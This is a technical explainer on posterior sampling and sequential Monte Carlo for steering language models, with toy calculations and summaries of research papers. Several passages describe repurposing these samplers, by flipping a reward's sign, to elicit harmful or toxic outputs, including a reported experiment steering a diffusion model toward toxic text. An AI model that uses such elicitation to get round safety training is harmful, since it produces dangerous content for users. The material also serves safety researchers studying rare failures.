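# Sequential Monte Carlo and Posterior Sampling for Steering and Attacking Language Models

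## Conditioning a language model on a property of its output

A language model generates text by random sampling, so the same prompt can yield different answers, some far more likely than others. Posterior sampling means drawing only texts that have a chosen property, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns them. The property may be desirable, such as valid code or a polite tone, or harmful, such as abuse or help with something dangerous. Sequential Monte Carlo is a family of algorithms for this task. They extend many partial texts in parallel, copy the ones that seem likely to end up with the property, and drop the rest. Developers use such methods to steer models, and safety researchers use them to find rare failures. An attacker who controls how a model samples can use the same methods.

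### How a model gives every text a probability

A token is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result, until it happens to draw a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its draws. For a text y with tokens y1, y2, …, yT,

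p0(y) = p0(y1) · p0(y2 | y1) · … · p0(yT | y1, …, yT−1) · p0(end | y1, …, yT),

where the vertical bar reads "given". Here p0 stands for the base model, meaning whichever model one starts from, with or without safety training. A prompt enters as extra text behind every bar, so one model has a different p0 for each prompt.

These products need not sum to one over all finite texts. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives an example with a two-letter alphabet in which only another b can follow a b. A text that reaches a b therefore never ends, and the probabilities of the finite texts sum to less than one. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023), which uses the product formula above, assumes that they sum to one. In practice, a cap on length removes the problem.

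*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) points out that one can thus both sample texts from a language model and compute the probability of any given text. Most distributions don't allow both. For example, one can specify exactly which texts one wants, and in what proportions, and still have no practical way to sample any.

### The target distribution

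To ask for a property, one chooses a potential φ(y), a non-negative score that says how strongly a complete text y has it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, define the target distribution by multiplying the base model by the potential:

target(y) = p0(y) φ(y) / Z, with Z = the sum of p0(y) φ(y) over all texts y.

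Z is the normalising constant that makes the target sum to one. Nobody can compute it directly for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible text. The potential might come from a classifier that detects toxic language, a checker that verifies a solution, or a model of human preferences.

The simplest potential φ(y) is 1 if the text y has a property S and 0 if it does not. Z is then p(S), the probability that the base model produces a text with the property, and the target is the base model's distribution given S. Statisticians call this distribution the posterior and the base model the prior. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses the same terms for a filter on risky answers, where Z is the share of probability that remains after filtering.

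The posterior preserves the base model's relative probabilities among texts that satisfy the constraint. Kim and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one placing the first cultivation of potatoes in South America and the other in Africa. If both satisfy the constraint and the base model makes the South American sentence 100 times more likely, it is also 100 times more likely in the posterior. Conditioning on bad behaviour likewise preserves the relative probabilities of the model's own failures. Safety researchers care about the posterior for this reason, since a hand-written example of misbehaviour might be something the model would hardly ever produce.

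Many properties come in degrees. If a reward r(y) scores each text, the usual potential is φ(y) = exp(βr(y)), where β sets how much the reward counts. At β = 0 the target is the base model, and as β grows the target concentrates on the texts with the highest reward.

### A toy model

A model with four possible texts is enough to follow most of the later arguments by hand. Its first token is a with probability 0.9 or b with probability 0.1. After a, the text ends badly with probability 0.01; after b, with probability 0.5. The probability of a bad ending is therefore

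0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.009 + 0.05 = 0.059.

We get the posterior for bad endings by removing the texts that end well and dividing the probability of each remaining text by 0.059, their total probability. For good endings, we remove the texts that end badly and divide by 0.941.

| Text | Base model | Given a good ending | Given a bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, ends well | 0.891 | 0.947 | 0 |
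| a, ends badly | 0.009 | 0 | 0.153 |
| b, ends well | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0 |
| b, ends badly | 0.050 | 0 | 0.847 |

Conditioning on the ending also changes the distribution of the first token. The first token is b with probability about 0.85 given a bad ending and about 0.05 given a good one, compared with 0.1 without conditioning. A sampler that chooses the first token as usual and only forces the ending therefore gets the wrong distribution, because it starts with b a tenth of the time in both cases. Kim and colleagues describe the same fault in a real model that is barred from using a certain word. Blocking the word at the point where it would appear guarantees its absence, but the true posterior also gives less probability to openings that tend to lead to it.

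### One sign change

The target is defined the same way whether the property is good or bad. Replacing φ with 1 − φ turns the posterior over good endings into the posterior over bad ones. In the reward case, replacing r with −r turns φ into 1/φ. If the toy model has a reward of +1 for a good ending and −1 for a bad one, with β = 1, the probability of a bad ending under the target is 0.008, down from 0.059 without the reward. Reversing the sign of the reward raises it to 0.32. At β = 3, the probability is 0.00016 with the original reward and 0.96 with the reversed one.

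Zhao and colleagues warn in their paper's impact statement that techniques for sampling harmless text could, "with a single sign change, be repurposed for generating samples" of harmful text. In their list of example targets, the reward has a plus-or-minus sign in front of it. They add that the danger comes from malevolent users with access to the model's weights, the parameters that let someone run the model on their own machine.

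*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an accidental flip. While the researchers were training a model on people's ratings of story continuations, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty that keeps the model close to natural language, so the model kept writing fluently while it optimised for the lowest ratings. Raters had been told to score sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered this "maximally bad output" only when training had finished.

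*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) contains a small slip. Its example is a chatbot that must never curse, but it defines a potential that equals 1 if the text contains a curse and 0 otherwise. Read literally, that specifies a chatbot that curses in every reply. The paper's next sentence makes clear that the reverse is intended.

Defenders as well as attackers sample from target distributions that favor harmful outputs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), for example, describes a method that finds low-reward texts in order to train the model to produce them less often.

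### Rejection sampling and what it costs

The oldest way to draw from a posterior is also the simplest. Draw a text from the base model; if it has the property, keep it; if it does not, throw it away and draw again. This is rejection sampling, and it is exact. The chance that the first text one keeps is some particular y is

p0(y) + (1 − p(S)) p0(y) + (1 − p(S))² p0(y) + … = p0(y) / p(S),

where each term allows for one more failed draw before y turns up. The right-hand side is the posterior.

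If each draw succeeds with probability p(S), rejection sampling needs 1/p(S) draws on average. In the toy model, a good ending takes 1.06 draws on average and a bad one takes 17. Rejection sampling with a reward potential φ also requires a known upper bound M on φ. Each text y is kept with probability φ(y)/M, so it takes M/Z draws on average to keep one. With β = 1, this is 1.05 draws for the toy model's safe target and 5.4 for the flipped one.

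Real probabilities are often much smaller. When Kim and colleagues sampled 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, 0.23% of them, or one in 435, contained the word "amazing". Getting a happy ending to a story with a gloomy opening took 200 draws from a version of GPT-2, an older model. For a tiny model trained on children's tales, Zhao and colleagues report that rejection sampling can need hundreds of thousands of draws to produce stories that a classifier rates as more than 99% likely to be toxic.

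The probability that an output has a given property depends as much on the prompt as on the property. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) drew 50 million short replies to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, another small open model, and counted how often the replies had various properties. The model mentioned ChatGPT in about one in 270 replies when asked how to get AI to make a video of someone giving a speech, but in only about one in 98,000 when asked to write up a wrestling match. Harmful answers can be similarly rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found queries for which the first harmful output appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

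*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that rejection sampling is fast when Z is near one but can be "unusably slow" when Z is small. Importance sampling, sequential Monte Carlo and twist functions are meant to avoid most of the draws that rejection sampling discards, but they usually sacrifice exactness.

Rejection sampling has the advantage that it does not require access to the model's weights, which bears on the remark by Zhao and colleagues about them. Anyone who can repeat a query and recognise the answer they want can run it, though a provider may limit the number of queries.

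### How far the posterior lies from the base model

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and it is not symmetric, so there are two ways to compare a target with a sampler q that tries to imitate it:

- forward KL(target ‖ q) is the average of log(target(y)/q(y)) over texts drawn from the target;
- reverse KL(q ‖ target) is the average of log(q(y)/target(y)) over texts drawn from the sampler.

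KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Forward KL is high when a sampler misses parts of the target, and reverse KL is high when it produces texts that are unlikely under the target. Xun and colleagues call avoiding the first failure coverage and avoiding the second realism.

Suppose a sampler for the toy model's bad endings always produces "b, ends badly". Its reverse KL is only log(1/0.847) = 0.17 nats because that text is the typical failure, but its forward KL is infinite because it never produces the failure that starts with a. A sampler that always produces the rarer "a, ends badly" also has infinite forward KL, but its reverse KL is 1.88 nats. Since a single missing text can make forward KL infinite, Xun and colleagues cap how much any one text can contribute.

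For a yes-or-no property, the distance from the posterior to the base model has a very simple form. Every text with the property has its probability multiplied by the same factor, 1/p(S). The logarithm of the ratio is therefore the same for all of them, and so is its average:

KL(posterior ‖ base model) = log(1/p(S)).

For good endings in the toy model this is log(1/0.941) = 0.06 nats. For bad endings it is log(1/0.059) = 2.83. These are the costs of rejection sampling on a logarithmic scale, since e to the power 2.83 is 17. (In the other direction the divergence is infinite, because the base model produces texts that the posterior rules out.)

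Kim and colleagues also prove that no distribution that always has the property lies closer to the base model. For any such distribution q,

KL(q ‖ base model) = KL(q ‖ posterior) + log(1/p(S)),

and the first term on the right is never negative. The sampler that always writes "b, ends badly" lies 3.00 nats from the base model: the unavoidable 2.83, plus 0.17 for ignoring the other failure.

A similar identity connects the reward target with the way companies train chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training raises a model's average reward and charges a penalty for drifting from the base model. Written with β as above, the objective for a model π is

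average r under π − (1/β) KL(π ‖ base model) = (1/β) [log Z − KL(π ‖ target)].

Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when π equals the target p0(y) exp(βr(y))/Z. Korbak and colleagues, who divide the reward by β instead of multiplying, conclude that such training is a form of Bayesian inference that minimises reverse KL. They note that without the penalty, the best model would produce only the highest-scoring text. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof for AI agents that act over many steps. This view is useful in practice because it separates two kinds of failure, choosing the wrong target and sampling badly from the right one.

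Steering and elicitation therefore define their targets in the same way, but differ in how hard those targets are to reach. In the toy model, the harmful posterior is 2.83 nats away and the harmless one 0.06. This difference depends only on how rare the outputs are. The posterior for the harmless word "amazing" is 6.1 nats from Gemma-2B, further than the posterior for a bad ending is from the toy model. If safety training cuts a model's bad answers to one in a million, the posterior for them is 13.8 nats away. That is a real obstacle for someone who can only sample repeatedly, but much less of one for someone who can influence the text before it is complete. Once the toy model's first token is b, good and bad endings are equally likely, and each takes two draws on average.

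## Importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo, step by step

Rejection sampling throws away every draw that lacks the property. Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which the property is more common, then corrects for the difference between the two distributions. Sequential Monte Carlo makes the same correction token by token, so it can abandon unpromising texts early.

### Importance weights

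The distribution one actually draws from is the proposal, written q. It can be any sampler that reports the probability of each text it produces, such as the base model with a different prompt. Each text y drawn from q gets an importance weight:

w(y) = p0(y) φ(y) / q(y).

Texts that q produces too often get low weights, and texts that it produces too rarely get high ones. Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019), in *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, a tutorial, show in one line that the weights average to the normalising constant:

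average of w under q = sum of q(y) · p0(y) φ(y) / q(y) = sum of p0(y) φ(y) = Z.

The mean weight of N draws is therefore an unbiased estimate of Z. It may be far off in any one run, but the errors average to zero over many runs. This holds for every N, even N = 1, as long as q gives nonzero probability to every text that has nonzero probability under the target.

In the toy model, bad endings have total probability Z = 0.059. Suppose the proposal picks the first token with a fair coin and then always ends badly. The text "a, ends badly" has weight 0.009/0.5 = 0.018, and "b, ends badly" has weight 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The proposal draws each text half the time, so the expected weight is 0.059, which equals Z.

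To get samples as well as an estimate of Z, we draw N texts and pick one with probability proportional to its weight. This is called self-normalised importance sampling because it divides each weight by the sum of all N weights. With N = 2, if the toy proposal yields one text of each kind, the method picks b with probability 0.1/0.118 = 0.847, which is exactly b's posterior probability. But half of all pairs consist of two identical texts, so the weights have no effect on which text is returned. Over all pairs, the probability of returning b is only 0.67, though it approaches 0.847 as N grows.

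### When the proposal almost never hits

If the proposal is the base model itself and the property is yes-or-no, the weight is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, so the estimate of Z is the fraction of hits. If the property has probability one in a million and each run draws 1,000 texts, about 999 runs in 1,000 contain no hit and give an estimate of zero. The remaining run gives an estimate of one in a thousand, which is a thousand times too high. The estimates average out to the correct value across runs, but no single run gives a useful one. Self-normalised sampling usually has no text to pick from, because every weight is zero. Bringing the typical error down to 10% of Z would take about 100 million draws.

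Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, cite a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of draws importance sampling needs grows exponentially with the forward KL divergence from the target to the proposal. If the proposal is the base model, that divergence is log(1/p(S)), so importance sampling needs on the order of 1/p(S) draws, the same as rejection sampling. Importance sampling only helps if the proposal is closer to the target than the base model is.

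A proposal can also produce a bad ending on every draw and still give a misleading estimate. Suppose one always ends badly but starts with "a" 99.9% of the time. In 100 draws, there is a 90% chance that "b" never appears. All the weights are then equal, which looks ideal, but the estimate of Z is 0.009, less than a sixth of the true value. The weights don't show the error because no texts starting with "b" were drawn.

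Long texts make this worse, because the weight of a text is a product with one factor for each token. Suppose each token multiplies the weight by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The average weight stays at 1, but after 100 tokens the average squared weight is 1.25 to the power 100, or about five billion. It would take roughly that many draws to reduce the typical error to the size of the quantity being estimated. Naesseth and colleagues note that the variance generally grows exponentially with length, and that one draw soon has nearly all the weight, which they call weight degeneracy. In their example with five draws, this happens by the sixth step.

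### The algorithm

Sequential Monte Carlo acts before the weights become that unequal. It needs an intermediate score, or twist function, ψ, that estimates the average potential of each partial text's completions. A person can write this function by hand, or a network can learn it. The function ψ is set to 1 for the empty text and equals φ for a complete text.

1. Start N particles, each an empty text with weight 1.
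2. Extend every unfinished particle by one token drawn from the proposal q.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by p0(new token)/q(new token), and by ψ(text with the new token)/ψ(text without it).
4. Compute the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.
5. If it is below a chosen threshold, record the average weight and resample: draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement, with probability proportional to weight. Then set all weights back to 1.
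6. Repeat from step 2 until every particle has ended. A finished particle keeps its weight while it waits, but resampling can still copy or drop it.
7. Multiply the recorded averages together, and then by the average of the final weights. The product is the estimate of Z. To get a text, pick a final particle with probability proportional to its weight.

The effective sample size is N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle holds all the weight. Chan and colleagues use ten particles in most of their experiments and resample when the effective sample size falls below nine. Without resampling, the scores in step 3 cancel from one token to the next, leaving the ordinary importance weight p0(y)φ(y)/q(y).

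### The toy model with the wrong scores

In the toy model, the correct score for a bad ending is 0.01 after a and 0.5 after b. Suppose our guesses are 0.02 and 0.4. The proposal draws the first token from the base model and then always picks the bad ending. Without weights, this is the faulty sampler from the previous section, which forces the bad ending without adjusting the first token's probabilities to account for it.

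With 100 particles, about 90 start with a and get weight 0.02, and about 10 start with b and get weight 0.4. The average weight is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.058.

The effective sample size is about 21, so the algorithm resamples. Now about 31 particles start with a and 69 with b. The forced ending then multiplies each weight by the probability that the base model would have ended badly, divided by the score. That is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 after a and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 after b. The average of this correction is

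0.310 × 0.5 + 0.690 × 1.25 = 1.017,

and the product 0.058 × 1.017 is 0.059, the correct value.

| First token | Probability | Guessed score | Share after resampling | Second weight | Contribution to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.310 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.690 | 1.25 | 0.050 |

The last column shows why the error disappears. The contribution of a is 0.9 × 0.02 × (0.01/0.02), so the guessed score of 0.02 cancels. This still holds on average after resampling. Resampling picks a particle with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight, and the recorded average is the total divided by N. The total cancels when we multiply the two, so each particle passes on its own weight divided by N, on average. Zhao and colleagues state that, for language models, the estimate is unbiased whatever the intermediate scores. The exception is when a text that could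 still become a hit gets a score of zero. If the guess after a were 0, every particle that starts with a would be dropped at the first resampling, and the estimate would settle at 0.05.

Wrong scores make the estimate noisier. With the correct scores, every second weight in this example would be exactly 1. The guessed scores give weights of 0.5 and 1.25, which add only a little noise. Swapping the two guesses, so that a gets 0.4 and b gets 0.02, adds much more. Resampling then fills the population with a, and in more than half of all runs with 100 particles no b survives. The estimate of Z is about 0.009 in those runs and about 0.1 in a run where a single b survives. The long-run average is still 0.059, though hardly any run comes near it.

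### Why the samples are only approximate

Although the average is exact, the texts that the algorithm returns do not follow the posterior exactly. With ten particles in the toy model, there is a 35% chance that none starts with b, and resampling can only copy existing particles. The sampler therefore returns b at most 65% of the time, however good the scores are, although b has 85% of the posterior probability.

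The mathematical reason is that picking a particle means dividing by the sum of the weights, which is random. Chan and colleagues prove that importance sampling gives unbiased estimates of Z and of the unnormalised target p0(y)φ(y) for any text y. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives the estimated probability of the text, which is correct only in the limit of many draws. The same is true of sequential Monte Carlo.

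One can at least bound the remaining error. The logarithm of the estimate is on average below log Z, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equal overestimate raises it. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, point out that this average shortfall is an upper limit on the reverse KL between the sampler and the posterior. So for two samplers with the same target, the one with the higher average log estimate has the tighter bound, even when Z is unknown.

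### Copies and cost

Resampling reduces weight degeneracy, but it also makes the particles less diverse. It replaces the dropped particles with duplicates of others, which share every token written so far. Even when all weights are equal, drawing 100 particles with replacement from 100 leaves only about 63 distinct ones, which is why it makes sense to resample only when the effective sample size is low. Two copies can differ in their later tokens, but the algorithm never revises the earlier ones, so after enough rounds all the particles may descend from a single opening. The effective sample size does not reflect this loss of diversity because it depends only on the weights, and a hundred copies of one text have equal weights.

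More particles help with both problems, but each one needs its own run of the model for every token. Particles can run in parallel, and copies can share the computation for their common opening. Chan and colleagues timed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a task of writing structured data. Ordinary sampling took 0.33 seconds per example, while sequential Monte Carlo over two combined prompts took 4.6 seconds with 10 particles and 19.5 with 75. Combining the two prompts token by token without particles took 1.9 seconds, so part of the overhead comes from the second prompt.

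### From tracking to text

Naesseth and colleagues trace the ingredients of sequential Monte Carlo to sequential importance sampling in 1969 and a resampling scheme from 1987. In the early 1990s, three groups combined them into particle filters, which infer a changing hidden state, such as the position of a moving object, from noisy measurements. The algorithm uses each new measurement to identify which particles are doing well. When a text has a potential only at the end, there is no such signal along the way, so the intermediate score has to supply it.

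Researchers applied particle methods to neural sequence models before the current generation of chatbots. For example, *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) cites a 2018 paper by Lin and Eisner on "neural particle smoothing". Lew and colleagues brought the approach to large language models in a 2023 workshop paper, along with LLaMPPL, a programming library in which the user writes the constraint and the software runs the sampler.

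Lew and colleagues' main example asks a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. The usual method, token masking, forbids only tokens that would immediately break the rule. It let the model begin words with "mortg" and "infl", which are still short enough, but then left it no sensible way to continue. Lew and colleagues can use the same masking as a proposal, but they multiply the particle's weight by the total probability that the model gave the allowed tokens before masking. When that probability is close to zero, the particle loses most of its weight and is likely to be dropped at resampling. The forced ending in the toy model works the same way.

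They also compare their method with beam search, which also keeps several partial texts but looks for the single most probable one. For the prompt "The Fed says", a thorough beam search returned "no". The model assigns that reply a probability of only about one in 125,000, but each long reply is even less likely, because the probability of long replies is spread over so many variants. Sampling from the posterior avoids this bias towards short texts.

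To limit duplicates, Lew and colleagues extend each particle several times and then cut the larger set back to N without replacement, adjusting the weights so that the estimate of Z stays unbiased. In their one quantitative experiment, they looked for completions likely under two prompts at once. A proposal that used both prompts gave a higher average log estimate than one that used only the first. The target was the same, so the difference came from the proposal.

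### Three variants from 2026

Chan and colleagues (March 2026) generalise that two-prompt problem. Their target combines the probabilities that several models or prompts give to a whole text, using the product, average, minimum or maximum. The intermediate score applies the same rule to the probabilities of the partial texts. If the models split text into different tokens, the algorithm works byte by byte, which is far slower, taking 76 to 155 seconds per example with ten particles.

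Multiplying the next-token probabilities at each step and rescaling can give different results from taking the product over whole texts. In a test with GPT-2 and the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", the stepwise method favoured bland replies such as "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word under both prompts. The product over whole texts favoured "Carl Sagan". Its log probabilities had a correlation of 0.96 with those from a prompt that explicitly specified a physicist and author, compared with 0.09 for the stepwise method.

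The product and the minimum, which favour texts to which all the models assign high probability, did best. On a word-sorting task, the minimum raised Llama's accuracy to 43%, from 37% with the better prompt. Averaging two distributions can't beat the better one, even with perfect sampling, because the accuracy of the average lies between their accuracies. There were no gains on multiple-choice questions, and on school mathematics another model, Qwen, scored 79% with the minimum, compared with 85% with its better prompt.

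*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, posted April 2026) addresses both the intermediate score and the duplicates. It estimates the score during sampling, rather than learning it in advance, by having the model write a couple of continuations and scoring those. After resampling, an extra step uses this estimate to try to replace the latest stretch of a duplicated, low-scoring particle with a new one. The step follows the Metropolis–Hastings rule. It computes the ratio of target to proposal probability for both stretches, always accepts the new stretch if its ratio is at least as high, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new ratio divided by the old. Done correctly, such moves make the duplicates differ without changing the distribution that the particles represent.

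The paper departs from the textbook method, citing speed and results, by aiming the replacement step at a different target from the main sampler's and applying it only to low-scoring duplicates. The standard proof of convergence therefore does not cover the procedure as a whole. The method is "training-free" in that the language model's weights stay fixed, but it still needs a source of reward. The paper used a trained reward model for mathematics and science, and unit tests for code. The method can also use a lot of computation. On a set of coding problems, accuracy was still rising at about 144,000 tokens per problem.

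The third variant is for diffusion language models, which start with every position masked and fill in the text over a series of steps rather than from left to right. A particle is therefore a whole draft at some stage of completion. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, August 2026) gives each particle several candidate next drafts. The algorithm scores the candidates, picks one with probability proportional to its weight, and uses their average weight to update the particle. Another version scores the candidates before resampling, so a particle chosen twice can continue as two different drafts. The technique comes from statistics, where *High-dimensional Filtering using Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2016) applied it to tracking problems with many unknowns.

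Chanchu and colleagues also correct an error in a 2025 tutorial, whose version of the algorithm multiplies by the new score but does not divide by the old one. Unlike a wrong score, this mistake does not cancel out. In the toy model with the guessed scores, it would count the first token's score twice, and the share of bad endings that start with a would be 0.9% instead of 15%, even with infinitely many particles.

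They tested the method by steering a small diffusion model towards toxic text, which it produced 0.3% of the time without steering. Drawing several complete texts and keeping the most toxic raised this to 2%. Ordinary sequential Monte Carlo with four particles reached 25%, and the two nested versions reached 39% and 40%. The extra candidates require more runs of the classifier that scores them but not of the language model, and their benefit levelled off at around 8 to 16 per particle. Doubling the number of particles to eight helped more, bringing even the ordinary version to 57%. These figures come from one model and 150 texts per setting, and the only other property tested was fluency.

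## Twist functions and controlled decoding

Sequential Monte Carlo can compensate for poor intermediate scores by using many particles, but good scores make most of those particles unnecessary. Every partial text has a perfect score, and a sampler that used these scores would need no resampling or correction. Nobody can compute them for a real model, so practical methods learn approximations from data.

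### The optimal twist

Let x be a partial text and c one way of completing it. The target gives the full text xc the probability p0(x) p0(c | x) φ(xc) / Z. Adding this up over all completions gives the probability that a text from the target starts with x:

target(starts with x) = p0(x) ψ*(x) / Z, with ψ*(x) = sum of p0(c | x) φ(xc) over all c.

The optimal twist ψ* is the average potential of the texts that the base model would write continuing from x. For a yes-or-no property, this is the probability that the finished text will have the property. In the toy model, the optimal twist for bad endings is 0.01 after a and 0.5 after b, so the share of bad endings that start with a is 0.9 × 0.01/0.059 = 0.153, as before. Only the ratio between the twists matters, because doubling both would also double the denominator.

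The optimal twist also obeys a one-step rule:

ψ*(x) = sum of p0(s | x) ψ*(xs) over all next tokens s.

For the empty text this gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, which is Z. Computing the optimal twist from the start of a text is therefore as hard as computing the normalising constant. (The algorithm in the previous section sets the empty text's score to 1, which only moves the factor Z into the first weight.)

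### A proposal that needs no correction

The previous section used scores to reweight tokens after drawing them. If a network can score every possible next token at once, the sampler can apply the scores before the draw:

q(s | x) = p0(s | x) ψ(xs) / [sum of p0(s′ | x) ψ(xs′) over all tokens s′].

Zhao and colleagues call this the twist-induced proposal, and prove that no other proposal gives the one-step weights a lower variance for the same twists. If the twists are exact, the one-step rule makes the denominator equal to ψ*(x). Each twist then cancels against the next one when we multiply the steps together, leaving

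q(y) = p0(y) φ(y) / Z,

which is the target. A single pass from left to right produces an exact sample, however rare the property is. In the toy model, the sampler starts with b with probability 0.1 × 0.5/0.059 = 0.847 and then always ends badly.

With the guessed scores of 0.02 and 0.4, it starts with b 69% of the time. Resampling reached the same share in the previous section, but by copying particles. The final weights correct the error as before.

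The last token needs special treatment because the potential often comes from a separate classifier that has to read the whole text, and running it on tens of thousands of possible last tokens would take too long. Zhao and colleagues choose the last token with a learned substitute for the classifier, then run the real classifier once on each finished text to set its weight, so the estimate of Z remains unbiased.

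Many methods use a proposal of this kind without the weights, which is the simplest form of controlled decoding. This takes little more compute than ordinary sampling, but every error in the twists affects the output.

### Twists as value functions

In reinforcement learning terms, the optimal twist ψ* is the value function of the base model, where the state is the partial text, the action is the next token and φ is a reward given at the end. It is the average reward obtained when the base model continues the text from that state.

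When the potential is exp(βr), researchers usually work with the soft value, (1/β) log ψ*(x). This is the maximum, over all strategies for continuing x, of the expected reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the base model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the same trade-off, but here it applies only to the rest of the text.

Controlled decoding, a well-known method, uses the average reward instead of the soft value. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a "prefix scorer" V(x) to predict the average reward r if the base model finishes the text. They then draw each token with probability proportional to p0(s | x) exp(λV(xs)), where λ sets the strength. They prove that this is optimal for an objective that penalizes only the KL divergence of the next token, and they note that this objective is more restrictive than the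 usual one for whole texts. Zhao and colleagues point out that the resulting sampler does not obviously match any natural target over whole texts. The scorer predicts the reward for text that the base model finishes unaided, but the sampler steers every later token too.

The toy model shows the effect when the reward is +1 for a good ending and −1 for a bad one, with a strength of 3. The safe target starts with b 5.3% of the time, because a steered model can still nearly always reach a good ending from there. Controlled Decoding starts with b only 0.6% of the time. With the reward reversed, the target starts with b 82% of the time and Controlled Decoding 68%. An advantage of Controlled Decoding is that V does not depend on λ, so one can adjust the strength without retraining. The soft value depends on β, though Zhao and colleagues suggest training one network that takes β as an input.

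### Choosing the highest score

Twists rank the possible next tokens, but always picking the highest-ranked token does not sample from the target, even with perfect twists. In the toy model's search for bad endings, b has the higher twist, so the sampler would always start with b and never find the 15% of failures that start with a.

Mudgal and colleagues propose a milder version. They draw K blocks of M tokens from the base model, keep the block with the highest score, and repeat. With one-token blocks, the toy model starts with b 65% of the time at K = 10 and 99.997% of the time at K = 100. The highest-score rule therefore overshoots the target of 85% when K is large, whereas resampling in proportion to the scores would get closer to it as K grows.

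That may not matter to someone who wants one good answer, but a safety researcher who wants to know which failures are typical has more reason to care about the missing 15%. Mudgal and colleagues tested their methods on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, with rewards for length, for being helpful and harmless, and for good summaries. They report that choosing block by block reached the same reward as choosing among complete answers, with up to ten times fewer candidates. Choosing by block also lets the user see each block as soon as it is chosen.

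### Five ways to learn a twist

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished text will have a desired property. The training data are all the prefixes of each labelled text, each given the label of the whole text. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the classifier's output by the base model's next-token probability and rescaling gives the probability of the token given the property. To save time, Yang and Klein consider only the 200 most likely tokens at each step. They don't weight the samples afterwards, and they acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee the property.

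The hardest test of FUDGE was to complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's 154 sonnets in the correct metre. GPT-2 Medium never succeeded alone, but it succeeded 44% of the time with FUDGE, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned version of the model. The automatic checker was narrow, and passed Shakespeare's own lines only 45% of the time. In one couplet, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear", and the sampler chose "pretty" first so that "clear" would fall there. A method that scored only the text so far would not have favoured "pretty" for this reason.

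The second approach is to minimize squared error, which Mudgal and colleagues do in two ways. The first samples a completion of the partial text x from the base model and fits V(x) to the reward of the completed text. The mean minimizes expected squared error, so V(x) approaches the average reward. This only works if the completions come from the base model. The second method fits V(x) to the average of V(xs) over the next token s, following the one-step rule, and uses actual rewards only for complete texts. Those texts can come from anywhere, but training needs the base model's next-token probabilities.

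Soft Q-learning applies the same one-step rule to the logarithms of the twists, so its loss penalizes relative rather than absolute errors. Mistaking a twist of 0.01 for 0.02 adds 0.48 to a squared-logarithm loss, as does mistaking 0.25 for 0.5. The same mistakes add 0.0001 and 0.06 to a squared-error loss. Samplers depend on the ratios between twists, so the logarithmic loss suits them better, though it cannot handle a potential of exactly zero.

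*SIXO* (Lawson, Raventós et al., 2022) uses noise-contrastive estimation to learn twists for particle filters, training a classifier to tell posterior samples from prior samples. In the toy model, 84.7% of bad endings and 10% of ordinary texts start with b, so with equal numbers of each, the odds that a text starting with b is a bad ending are 8.47 to 1. The odds for a text starting with a are 0.169 to 1. The ratio of these odds is 50, the same as the ratio of the optimal twists.

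The main example from Lawson and colleagues is a random walk that starts near zero, with a single measurement of 10 at the tenth step. This resembles a text whose potential is applied only at the end. If the scores ignore the later measurement, the particles stay around zero and almost all of them are dropped at the last step. A proposal that moves particles upwards is not enough, because resampling with those scores drops the particles that moved. Both the proposal and the twists have to account for the later measurement. Lawson and colleagues prove that if both are exact, the average log estimate equals log Z with any number of particles, even one.

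Zhao and colleagues adapted SIXO to language models and introduced the fifth approach, contrastive twist learning. For each length of partial text, it minimises the forward KL divergence from the target to the distribution that the current twists imply. The training step moves the twists in the direction

average of ∇ log ψ(x) under the target − average of ∇ log ψ(x) under the current twists,

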